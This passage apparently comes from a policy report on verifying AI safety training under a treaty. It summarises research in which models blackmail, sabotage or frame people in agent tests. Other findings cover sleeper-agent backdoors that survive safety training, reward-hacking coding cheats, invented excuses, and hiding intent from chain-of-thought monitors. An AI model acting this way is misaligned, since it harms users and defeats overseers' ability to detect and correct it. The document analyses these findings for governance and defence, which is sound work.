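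| Parameters | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.2% | 9.7% | 85% |
| 7 billion | 54.6% | 6.7% | 88% |
| 8 billion | 44.3% | 5.4% | 88% |
| 14 billion | 35.5% | 4.4% | 88% |
| 32 billion | 31.6% | 3.9% | 88% |

The same number of examples worked about equally well at every model size, relative to where each model started. This suggests that the number of examples needed is fixed rather than growing with model size. The evidence is limited because all five models had learned to reason from the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the most capable commercial models are probably many times larger than 32 billion parameters.

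The effect of more safety data also varies with the kind of request. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on all of WildJailbreak instead of 2,400 examples, unsafe answers to the jailbreaks in one test fell from 33% to 15%. Unsafe answers to plainly worded harmful requests in the same test barely changed, at just under 6%. So a small dose may be enough for plainly worded requests, while much more data still helps with jailbreaks. But Qwen did slightly worse on both kinds of request with the full set, so this pattern does not hold for every model.

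Small changes in wording can matter too. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on safety examples phrased as questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on examples phrased as instructions, such as a request to write a guide to breaking into a house. The models trained on questions complied more often with harmful instructions, although the topics and the number of examples were the same.

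Averages over such tests are a poor measure of the dangers that would most concern governments. A model could refuse 96% of harmful requests and still help with a rare one that could kill thousands of people. None of Wang and colleagues' eight categories is specifically about biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, so requests about these would have to be counted under headings such as violence or crime.

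### Small, well-chosen sets against large ones

Wang and colleagues' 1,000 selected examples produced safer models than the 40,000 in SafeChain, by 19 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 23 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Another 1,000 examples from Wang and colleagues' collection, which the AI judge had scored lower, produced a share of safe answers about 12 points lower than the best 1,000 did.

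Li and colleagues built a set of 2,400 examples chosen for variety. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as financial fraud. They identified the features that were active more often on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, then picked requests that together activated as many of these features as possible. They also added harmless requests that resembled harmful ones and had been wrongly flagged by a safety filter. In a test of the selection method alone, a model trained on 1,200 requests chosen this way gave 8.9% unsafe answers, compared with 13.1% for a model trained on 1,200 random requests from the same source.

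Fine-tuning Llama on the full set of 2,400 examples took 0.99 GPU-hours, while Li and colleagues put WildJailbreak's own training procedure at 289 GPU-hours. The model trained on the small set gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 10.8% for the model trained on all of WildJailbreak, and refused about as many harmless requests. A treaty that measured the dose in either examples or computing would therefore rank the developer of the less safe model higher. Such short training runs are not unusual. *R1-ACT* (2025) reports that safety fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model took 90 minutes on one GPU.

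Li and colleagues conclude that coverage of risks matters, not scale, but their results also give a reason to want more data. Qwen gave unsafe answers to 2.8% of harmful requests after training on all 19,000 examples of TRIDENT-Edge, compared with 9.7% after training on the small set. The small set scored better overall because it caused much less over-refusal (16% against 40%), and the score weights both kinds of error about equally. A government that cared mainly about dangerous answers could reasonably prefer the larger set.

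Small sets also depend on large collections. Wang and colleagues needed half a million requests to find their 1,000, and Li and colleagues chose theirs from two collections totalling about 100,000 requests. A minimum based on the final number of examples would not count this selection, while one based on the original collection would count all half a million requests even if the developer then chose badly from them.

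### Whether examples should explain reasons

Examples that include the reasoning behind an answer help some models and not others. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from their 1,000 examples, the share of safe answers from reasoning models dropped by 36 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 14 at 7 billion and 5 at 8 billion. In three ordinary chat models, the version without reasoning worked slightly better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which short, simple reasoning made models about as safe as longer reasoning did. An inspector therefore could not assume that longer explanations mean better data, and a minimum dose measured in tokens would encourage developers to write them.

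Anthropic found a larger effect in models that act as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as email. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would behave badly when that served its assigned goal. In three fictional scenarios, the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and on average it did so 22% of the time. They then trained it on different data:

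| Added training data | Tokens | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats that advise a person facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

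Ten thousand examples of the right behaviour, in scenarios very like the test, removed only a third of the bad behaviour. Examples that also showed why the behaviour was right removed most of the bad behaviour. The researchers repeated some of these comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set and got similar results, so the difference did not come from the number of examples. Nearly tripling the data with ethical reasoning helped further, which shows that quantity still matters when the examples are good.

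The advice chats achieved the same result with a twenty-eighth of the tokens. Their quality depended heavily on one step: Claude reread each draft answer and rewrote it to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The set made without it barely worked, even though it had almost the same number of requests, categories and tokens.

### From chat to agents

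Until Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour used ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this was enough while people mostly used the models for conversation, but not once the models acted as agents. *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter Anthropic post with the same title, reports that a scaled-down run of the company's safety training on a smaller model reduced bad behaviour in the agent scenarios only slightly, and that the improvement stopped early in the run. The dose-response curve for chat data was therefore nearly flat in agent scenarios, and more of the same data would probably not have helped.

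Small changes to the chats helped. Anthropic added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to its training conversations, but left the harmful requests unchanged. The tools were of no use for those requests, yet the model improved faster on the agent tests. Because the number of requests stayed the same, a minimum volume requirement would not distinguish the two datasets. Anthropic also trained models on documents and stories about well-behaved AI, which resemble pretraining data more than chats do.

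A treaty might therefore require a separate minimum number of examples for agents. Anthropic's results suggest that this could mislead too, since 3 million tokens of advice in ordinary chats had a larger effect than 30 million tokens of agents simply behaving well. Training on scenarios close to the test can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

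The company ran these tests on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues caution that they have no systematic evidence of how the methods work at other scales or for other developers. Better training data has not solved the problem across the industry either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes four further kinds of failure in leading models that act as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

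## Which training stages matter and how long their effect lasts

If a treaty required training stages instead of an amount of data, negotiators would have to decide which stages go on the list. Six entries are plausible:

| Stage | What goes in | What changes | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of pretraining data | A word list or classifier that picks out dangerous text | The model doesn't learn the removed material | The filter, its settings and the removed documents |
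| Safety material in pretraining or mid-training | Rewritten harmful text, refusals, stories about well-behaved AI | The habits a model brings to post-training | The documents and their place in the training order |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests paired with the answers the developer wants | The model's usual reply to a harmful request | The dataset, and copies of the model before and after |
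| Reinforcement learning on safety goals | Tasks, and a grader that scores the answers | Which of its possible answers the model favours | The tasks, the grader's instructions, scores and transcripts |
| Adversarial training | Inputs that make the model misbehave, with better answers | Behaviour on similar inputs | The inputs tried and the model's answers over time |
| Final check after the last update | Tests of the exact version for release | Nothing, unless the model fails | Results tied to that version |

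The final check is a test rather than a training stage, but it is listed because the other stages may have been applied to an earlier version of the model than the one being sold.

At least one developer, OpenAI, keeps records of this kind. It has agreed to show Apollo Research selected copies of models saved during training, relevant training data and records of training interventions, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A foreign government would also need proof that such records are genuine.

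### Filtering pretraining data

Filtering training data can have a very durable effect when the aim is to keep a narrow body of knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens and, for some of them, removed text on areas of biology that could be relevant to weapons. The strictest version removed every document flagged by a keyword list, about 8% of the main pretraining data and 9% of the data for a shorter final phase.

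The filtered models did much worse on tests of the removed subject and about as well as before on other tests. The effect of filtering lasted through deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens about that subject, more than ten times what post-training safeguards had withstood. It also lasted through further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, soon stopped working under the same Wikipedia training.

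But a filter has no effect on information that reaches the model after training. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it, as they might use a web page found with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two safeguards complement each other. The researchers also trained models on deliberately false biology to lower their scores on the dangerous subject further, but this often raised the scores.

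Running the classifier took 0.83% of the computing operations used in training, but the filter's share of GPU-hours looks much larger. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter for a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) puts a full training run for models of the same design at about 20,000 GPU-hours, which would make the filter's share about 14%. The filter's keyword search runs on ordinary processors, so the GPUs were probably idle for part of that time. A compute minimum measured in GPU-hours would count that idle time toward the developer's requirement.

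A filter against harmful text in general had a much less welcome effect. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. Each model then had ordinary instruction training, which included safety examples, and a round of harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests:

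| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags as well | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had not learned how to respond to harmful material because its training included none. The gains came from the text they substituted for the harmful material, including dialogues in which someone declines a harmful request and essays on why such requests are wrong. The tags that mark harmful passages also let the developer generate answers with a search that drops continuations likely to lead to a tag. The 8% therefore depends partly on how the finished model is run.

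Tice and colleagues instead filtered out discussion of AI, on the theory that models learn to behave like the AI systems described in their training data. They tested models on thousands of short scenarios, each with one well-behaved option and one misaligned option, such as evading a shutdown. Filtering cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Leaving the web text unfiltered and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the data, cut it to 9%. The researchers had written those documents around the test questions, but the results were similar on separate questions with no matching documents, where the rate fell from 40% to 22% with filtering and to 6% with the added documents.

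All three teams could truthfully report that they had filtered their pretraining data, but the effects differed. One filter removed dangerous knowledge, another made the model slightly more compliant with harmful requests, and the third moderately improved the model's choices. A treaty would therefore need to specify what kind of content developers must filter out and what they must add.

### When to introduce safety material

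Tests of timing don't consistently support starting safety material at the beginning of pretraining, though that seems the cautious choice. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags from *Safety Pretraining* at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Before this material was introduced, the models saw only the safest text.

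The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers:

| Method of generating answers | Safest start, tested right after pretraining | Safest start, tested after later maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 20% or 60% | About 20% |
| Search that avoids tagged content | 0% | 0% |

The best time to begin depends on how the product will generate answers, and the developer may change that method after release. Starting early did not clearly reduce ability. Average scores on standard tests were 37.2% when starting at 0% and 35.6% when starting at 60%.

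In this experiment, models that started training on safety material earlier also trained on more of it. A model that started 60% of the way through training saw 240 billion tokens of the mixture containing safety material, while one that started at the beginning saw all 600 billion. Sam and colleagues note that more of this material did not consistently produce a safer model, so the amount alone cannot explain the results. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to give every model the same amount at different points in training.

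Tice and colleagues found that training on documents about well-behaved AI only at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as training on them throughout. After post-training, a model trained on them throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on them only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which were synthetic documents. Training throughout used about eleven times as many synthetic tokens. A treaty that required safety material from the start of pretraining would also exclude companies that build on someone else's base model, although they could add the documents later at little cost.

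Zhao and colleagues' mid-training stage also comes late. Before any post-training, it reduced the attack success rate from 25–34% to 5–8% across the three sizes of the open model Qwen3 that they tested. General ability also rose steeply, from 29.8% to 58.6% in the smallest model. Part of that gain probably came from learning to answer questions at all, since the starting models had no instruction training and the mid-training data contained worked answers.

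The case for a late start may not apply to tags. When Maini and colleagues introduced them only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%, nearly four times the rate with tags in pretraining. But the model without tags in pretraining apparently also had no rewritten text or refusals in its pretraining data, so the timing of the tags may not explain the whole difference.

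### Completed stages that did not settle the result

A developer can complete a safety stage in good faith and still make a model worse in a way the treaty was meant to prevent. Tice and colleagues put all their models through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, including 26,000 on safety. The model previously trained on text about well-behaved AI made slightly more misaligned choices after post-training than before it. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples, which were mostly about misuse by people, and the test, which was about deception and power-seeking by AI.

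Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether completing three training stages protects a model from bad incentives later. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, first on documents about a set of rules, then on answers that followed the rules, and finally by reinforcement learning with an AI judge that rewarded following them. The rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. The three resulting models gave fewer harmful answers than the original and kept their scores on tests of science and instruction following. But two of them took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original when tested as agents.

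The researchers then continued training the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules. One experiment rewarded harmful answers to requests in a particular format. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. The models with safety training, some of which had completed all three stages and some only the first two, averaged 60%. After 120 steps, they differed little from the original model. When the researchers also rewarded following the rules on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

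The researchers' other experiment is closer to normal practice, since no responsible developer would choose those rewards. They trained models on coding tasks with flaws that allowed cheating. Such flaws are easy to introduce by mistake in a large collection of automatically scored tasks. On one set of new coding problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with safety stages also learned to cheat.

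The earlier stages did have lasting effects. The models with safety stages still cheated less on written tasks that were unlike the coding problems. But before giving 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not apply, for example because a makeshift knife was only a small weapon. The original model did this for only 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. Automatic monitors also caught fewer of the cheating attempts by models with safety stages. The safety training may have taught them to find excuses, which would make their misbehaviour harder to recognise.

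The experiment covers one fairly small model and a modest-sized safety program. Khursheed and colleagues also cite evidence that safety training can last longer. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model against covert actions, and the effect weakened only slightly under later training for capabilities. According to *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), earlier safety training can increase or reduce misbehaviour under reinforcement learning, depending on how the training environment is designed.

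High scores in a training log are also poor evidence that a reinforcement learning stage worked. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that, in simple test worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety goal, reinforcement learning reliably raised the reward but did not improve safety, and sometimes made it worse.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the classic example of a completed training stage that fails. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared in the input, and then to behave badly. The hidden behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests while the bad behaviour remained. The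 result shows that a developer could complete three of the six stages on the list and still release a dangerous model. It does not show how often such behaviour would arise by accident, because the researchers planted it.

### Why safety training can be shallow

One reason safety training is easy to lose is that it may mainly affect the start of an answer. This is the central finding of Qi and colleagues' *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

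> *P*(answer) = *P*(first token) × *P*(second token, given the first) × *P*(third token, given the first two) × …

Suppose a model without safety training begins its response by complying with 90% of harmful requests, and 80% of those compliant openings lead to harmful answers. It would then give harmful answers to 72% of the requests. If safety training reduces compliant openings to 1% and changes nothing else, the rate of harmful answers drops to 0.8%, which looks excellent in a test. But later training on an unrelated task might make the model more willing to comply in general and raise compliant openings to 50%. The rate of harmful answers would then be 40%, because 80% of compliant openings would still lead to them.

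Safety training can protect more of an answer than the standard method does. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models on pairs of better and worse answers, presenting the safety data in stages, and measured how strongly training suppressed each token of unsafe answers. Total suppression was about three times as large as with the standard method. Between the 20th and the 100th token, suppression averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. A treaty that lists training stages would count both methods as the same stage, although the curriculum method leaves much more protection in the body of an answer.

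### Losing safety in later training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training. *Safety Pretraining*, by Maini and colleagues, reports that all models had near-zero attack success rates after safety tuning. Fine-tuning on school mathematics then nearly quadrupled the rate, to 38.8%, for models without safety material in pretraining, but raised it only marginally for models with it. The fourfold rise implies a starting rate of around 10%, so "near-zero" seems to understate it. Testing the models only just after safety tuning would have shown little difference between them.

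Safety from mid-training survived better in Zhao and colleagues' more recent experiments. The mid-trained models largely kept their low attack success rates after supervised fine-tuning on general data without safety examples, while models without mid-training became less safe as the share of safety data fell. Much of the benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning that never rewarded safety.

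Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) were much more pessimistic in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which a model assigns trading ships to routes, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with over 100 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit pointed to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

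The researchers then replaced 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, a model that had read about profit-maximising dispatchers chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%.

These results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' more encouraging ones. Zhao and colleagues' later training contained nothing about safety, while Baines and colleagues' included a few examples that contradicted the earlier lesson. What a model learns in mid-training may survive later training on unrelated data but be lost quickly when the data contradicts it. A real dataset could easily contain 2% of contradictory examples, such as coding solutions that cheat to pass a test, without anyone noticing. However, the ship-assignment task is artificial, and a model may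 lose what it learned about an invented trading charter more easily than an aversion to violence that it has encountered in many forms.

Baines and colleagues also found that the change barely showed in conversation. The model now usually chose profit, but it could still recall the charter, and it stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose profit. Both models could have passed a final check based only on questions and answers.

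### Misbehaviour that spreads

Later training can also cause harm far outside its own subject. In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe data starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. One bad dataset on a single topic might therefore damage safety training on topics it doesn't cover.

Earlier stages have had mixed success in preventing this. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not help. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with being a well-behaved AI. The idea was that a model with this belief might learn to cheat on coding problems without becoming worse in other ways, but the documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

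*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports more success with a mid-training step meant to stop unsafe behaviour from spreading. The models were later fine-tuned on risky advice. In one version, the step reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 41% to 17% outside the subject of that advice, and from 49% to 21% within it. An existing method, which explicitly instructs the model in the training prompts to behave badly there, did about as well outside the subject and better within it. That method is applied during the later fine-tuning, so it would not count as an earlier safety stage.

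### Order, updates and the age of the list

If a treaty lists training stages without specifying their order, two developers could both comply by completing every stage, even if one finishes with safety training and the other follows the same safety training with months of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The evidence from later training suggests that the second developer's model is at greater risk of losing the effects of its safety training.

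Requiring safety training at the end would help, but not completely. A short final round may produce shallow safety that the next update removes, and safety training after reasoning training can somewhat reduce reasoning ability. Khursheed and colleagues' experiment shows that adding safety rewards alongside bad ones may slow the damage without preventing it. Developers would also have to find and remove the bad rewards, which is difficult to write into a list of required training stages.

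A model that passed its safety checks may no longer be safe after an update. Suppose a company completes all the stages in January and updates its model monthly. By December, customers are using a version eleven updates removed from the one that passed the final check. If a treaty required a full check after every update, and each check took six weeks, the company could no longer update monthly. A lighter check for small updates would take less time, but the size of an update is a poor guide to its danger, since Baines and colleagues reversed a model's behaviour with 164 examples. The treaty could instead require a short set of tests after every update, including tests in which the model has to act, and a full check at fixed intervals.

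Customers could also weaken a model's safety by fine-tuning it for their own work. A bank could do this unintentionally by training a model on its accounting questions, and the original developer may never see the result. A rule that applies only to the developer's own training would not cover such cases.

OpenAI already uses a final check to decide whether a model can advance. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and OpenAI also requires evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Approval therefore depends on the state of the model at each review, and OpenAI can choose how it trains.

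A gate can stop only the failures that its tests detect. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that a model built for long-running tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Under a treaty that had fixed the earlier tests in an annex, the model would have passed.

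Lists of required stages also go out of date. A list based on InstructGPT in 2022 would have included supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but left out training for agents and safety material in mid-training, which looks useful in several of the 2026 experiments. Anthropic's safety training before Claude 4 was almost entirely ordinary chats, so it would have satisfied such a list even as the company's models began to use tools.

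An outdated entry can also waste effort. If a developer found a way to teach safety through rewards alone, a treaty that required supervised fine-tuning would still make the developer run that stage. Treaty drafters could reduce this problem by describing what each stage must achieve and letting a technical body revise the examples every year. However, describing results in more detail would make the list less of an input measure.

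### Rules that forbid a practice

A treaty could also forbid harmful training practices. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. One is that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers.

Developers use a model's chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, because plans to cheat often appear in its reasoning. If a grader lowers the score for such plans, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and stop writing about it. Khursheed and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a monitor of the reasoning taught models to hide their intent. For this reason, they left the reasoning ungraded in their own reinforcement learning, so they could still read their models' excuses.

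This kind of ban needs no percentage, number of examples or conversion between chips. Developers can't meet it by relabelling other work as safety or by padding a dataset. It is also easy to follow, because they only have to withhold some text from a grader.

Even so, companies have broken this rule by accident. Graders had access to the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI discovered this after building a system to look for such cases. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the mistake had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The review adds that Anthropic has made the same mistake, in models including Mythos and Opus 4.6. Since two leading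 companies missed this in their own training runs, a treaty should probably require automatic searches for breaches and treat a promptly reported breach more leniently than a concealed one.

The ban would need careful wording, because a treaty that forbade all automated scoring of reasoning would outlaw several existing safety training methods. Wang and colleagues used an AI judge to choose safety examples with good reasoning for supervised fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues similarly filtered the reasoning in their mid-training data. Khursheed and colleagues did the same for fine-tuning, but did not judge the reasoning during reinforcement learning. A treaty that banned only rewards for reasoning in reinforcement learning would allow these methods, but would leave open how far a developer may use other means to train a model to write innocent-looking reasoning.

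Developers can also select indirectly for models whose reasoning looks clean, without any grader seeing the chain of thought. For example, a monitor might find a plan to cheat in the reasoning and alert an engineer, who changes the training tasks until the alerts stop. Banning this would prevent developers from acting on what their monitors find, so a treaty would have to tolerate some of it.

Other OpenAI practices could become prohibitions. The company says developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on training tasks, and frontier models should train without live internet access. The internet rule is fairly easy to state and test, but the cheating rule is much harder to follow because developers usually reward cheating only when they fail to notice it. OpenAI recommends using AI agents and human reviewers to clean the training tasks. It also recommends storing transcripts so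 that nobody can alter them, which would at least let an investigator find rewarded cheating afterwards.

Prohibitions can also become outdated. The ban on grading the chain of thought is useful only while models reason in readable text that reflects what they go on to do. If developers moved to models that reason mostly in internal activity, every company could comply and monitors would still have little to read.

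## Checking the three measures across borders

Lifland separates two things an inspector has to confirm when checking a company's safety compute share. The chips the inspector can see must be doing the work the company claims, and the company must not be using other chips the inspector can't see. The second is easier to confirm because it mainly involves counting chips.

### Counting the total

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could compare its records with the chips they find in data centres. They could also check electricity use, because a chip draws much more power when working than when idle.

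Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips, and each uses 1.5 kilowatts when working and 0.5 when idle, including its share of the cooling. Over two weeks the chips provide 33.6 million GPU-hours. If they work for 30 million of those hours, the site uses 46.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the company logs 5 million of the working hours as idle, the electricity use calculated from the logs is only 41.8 gigawatt-hours, but the meter still reads 46.8. The inspector can tell that about 5 million working hours are missing without learning anything about the work. Real chips use different amounts of power for different jobs, so a small gap would be weak evidence of missing hours.

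The UN board describes power meters that detect tampering and report remotely, along with similar monitors for data passing between chips. Data centres could add both to existing hardware. Even these readings can be sensitive, since a state may not want a rival to know where its AI computing is or how much it has.

Meters can't detect chips in an undeclared building, and inspectors who stay in one country miss the chips its companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a newsletter analysis from November 2026, estimates that about a fifth of China's AI computing is in other countries. It also estimates that rented computing, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s, makes up a third of what China can use to train the most advanced models. In April, before changing its model, ChinaTalk had put the overall share abroad at more than a third, so such outside estimates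 can change a lot.

A US rule of 16 November requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing. A data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers may count as breaking the rule. The rule is an export control, but treaty inspectors could check similar customer records to see who was using which rented chips, if the host countries agreed to share the records.

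### Classifying the work

A power meter cannot distinguish an hour of refusal training from an hour of training on code. To tell them apart, an inspector needs the training code, the data and the other details in Dean and Larsen's log, the same details a company most wants to keep from competitors.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing and check whether they are capabilities research. This works well for checking a ceiling. Suppose 200 large jobs use 80% of a company's computing and 50,000 small ones use the rest. Inspectors could review all 200 and be confident about most of the total. But the work that meets a 10% safety minimum could consist entirely of small jobs, where inspectors would have to rely on samples or the company's labels. Westover and Sheffield treat activities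 that use very little computing as negligible, which is reasonable for each one alone but not if thousands of them make up the whole safety share.

If small jobs escaped review, companies would also have a reason to split large jobs into smaller ones. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, derive a way to detect this practice from information that cloud providers could realistically have. Recognising that small jobs belong together doesn't show what they were for.

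An inspector could do some of the checking without reading the files. Many recent AI chips support confidential computing, in which two parties agree on a program, each supplies data that the other cannot see, and both learn only the result. Such a program could read a company's logs and release a single number, the safety share. The UN board warns that the protection is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could make. The program would also produce the wrong share if the company's logs were false.

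*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes tapping a data centre's network to tie disclosures to the computing work done there. A separate evaluation environment would produce each disclosure in a format both sides agreed beforehand. Repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring would protect the system, so neither side would have to trust the other's digital equipment. An inspector could get strong evidence that a particular job ran, but the two governments would still need to agree on which jobs count as safety work.

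AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could also estimate how much a company would gain by building the findings of its safety research into its best models. The regulator would then adjust the minimum according to those gains. An auditor from the company's own country with full access might be able to do this, but a foreign inspector could hardly do it without learning how the best models work.

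### The audit and its 6% error

Dean and Larsen list seven ways a company could game the figures that an outside auditor would check. They worry most about work done on computers outside the company and capabilities research placed in the wrong category. Both can happen without an outright lie, as staff drift towards whatever the rules don't count. They therefore want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company does neither.

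Executives could still deceive the auditor, and employees could deceive the executives. But Dean and Larsen expect a disclosure requirement to prompt a good deal of internal checking, because chief executives and boards will want to be sure they are not publishing falsehoods. AI Futures Project's earlier plan would give auditors the same access as privileged employees. It also suggests that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh.

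Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a binding limit has a strong incentive to misreport. They think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% despite that incentive. The figure is their estimate for a proposed procedure and does not come from trial audits.

Their summary of the claim does not specify what the 6% is a percentage of. It could mean 6 percentage points of the company's total computing or 6% of the reported figure. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capabilities take 20% of all computing. An error of 6% of that figure would be only 1.2 points, which seems remarkably small for a company trying to mislead its auditors. Percentage points are therefore the likelier meaning, but the difference matters a great deal for a safety minimum:

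| Reported safety share | True share if the report is 6 points too high | True share if 6% of the reported figure is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 9.4% |
| 25% | 19% | 23.5% |

With a 6-point error, a company could appear to meet a 10% minimum while omitting three fifths of the required safety computing, or a 25% minimum while omitting about a quarter. To ensure a true 10%, a treaty would have to require a reported 16%, and to ensure 25%, a reported 31%. Honest companies would also have to provide the extra six points.

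The error is larger if the minimum applies only to research. In Dean and Larsen's first example, research takes 68% of computing, so an error of 6 percentage points of all computing equals 8.8 points of research computing. A reported research share of 10% could be as little as 1.2%, and a reported 25% as little as 16%. After the slowdown in their second example, research takes only 30% of computing, and the same error equals 20 points.

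Mislabelling research can distort the reported safety share more than hiding chips. If a company hides 6% of its chips and correctly reports that 10% of the remaining computing is for safety, the true share is still at least 9.4%. If it shows all its chips and reports 10%, but 6 points of that is capabilities research, the true share is 4%. To enforce a safety minimum, inspectors should therefore put more effort into checking how computing is classified than into finding the last few chips. For a ceiling on capabilities research, hiding 6% of the chips can conceal about as much research as mislabelling their use.

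Dean and Larsen designed their audit for such a ceiling and discuss a limit of 15%. A company under a safety minimum has further ways to inflate its figure, such as running trivial experiments on idle chips, and auditors of a ceiling have little reason to look for these. If nobody checked for them, the error could be larger than 6 points. More frequent reports would not average out the error, because a company under pressure would misreport in the same direction every time.

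Mistakes can also make an honest company look guilty. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post on the same network-tap design, cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. It calls for tests that identify typical false alarms and their causes. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of further disclosures and investigations to determine whether the cause was technical error or malice. This process would be hard to apply to a disputed label, because both governments might accept every fact about an interpretability experiment and still disagree about whether it was safety work.

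### Committing to a dataset

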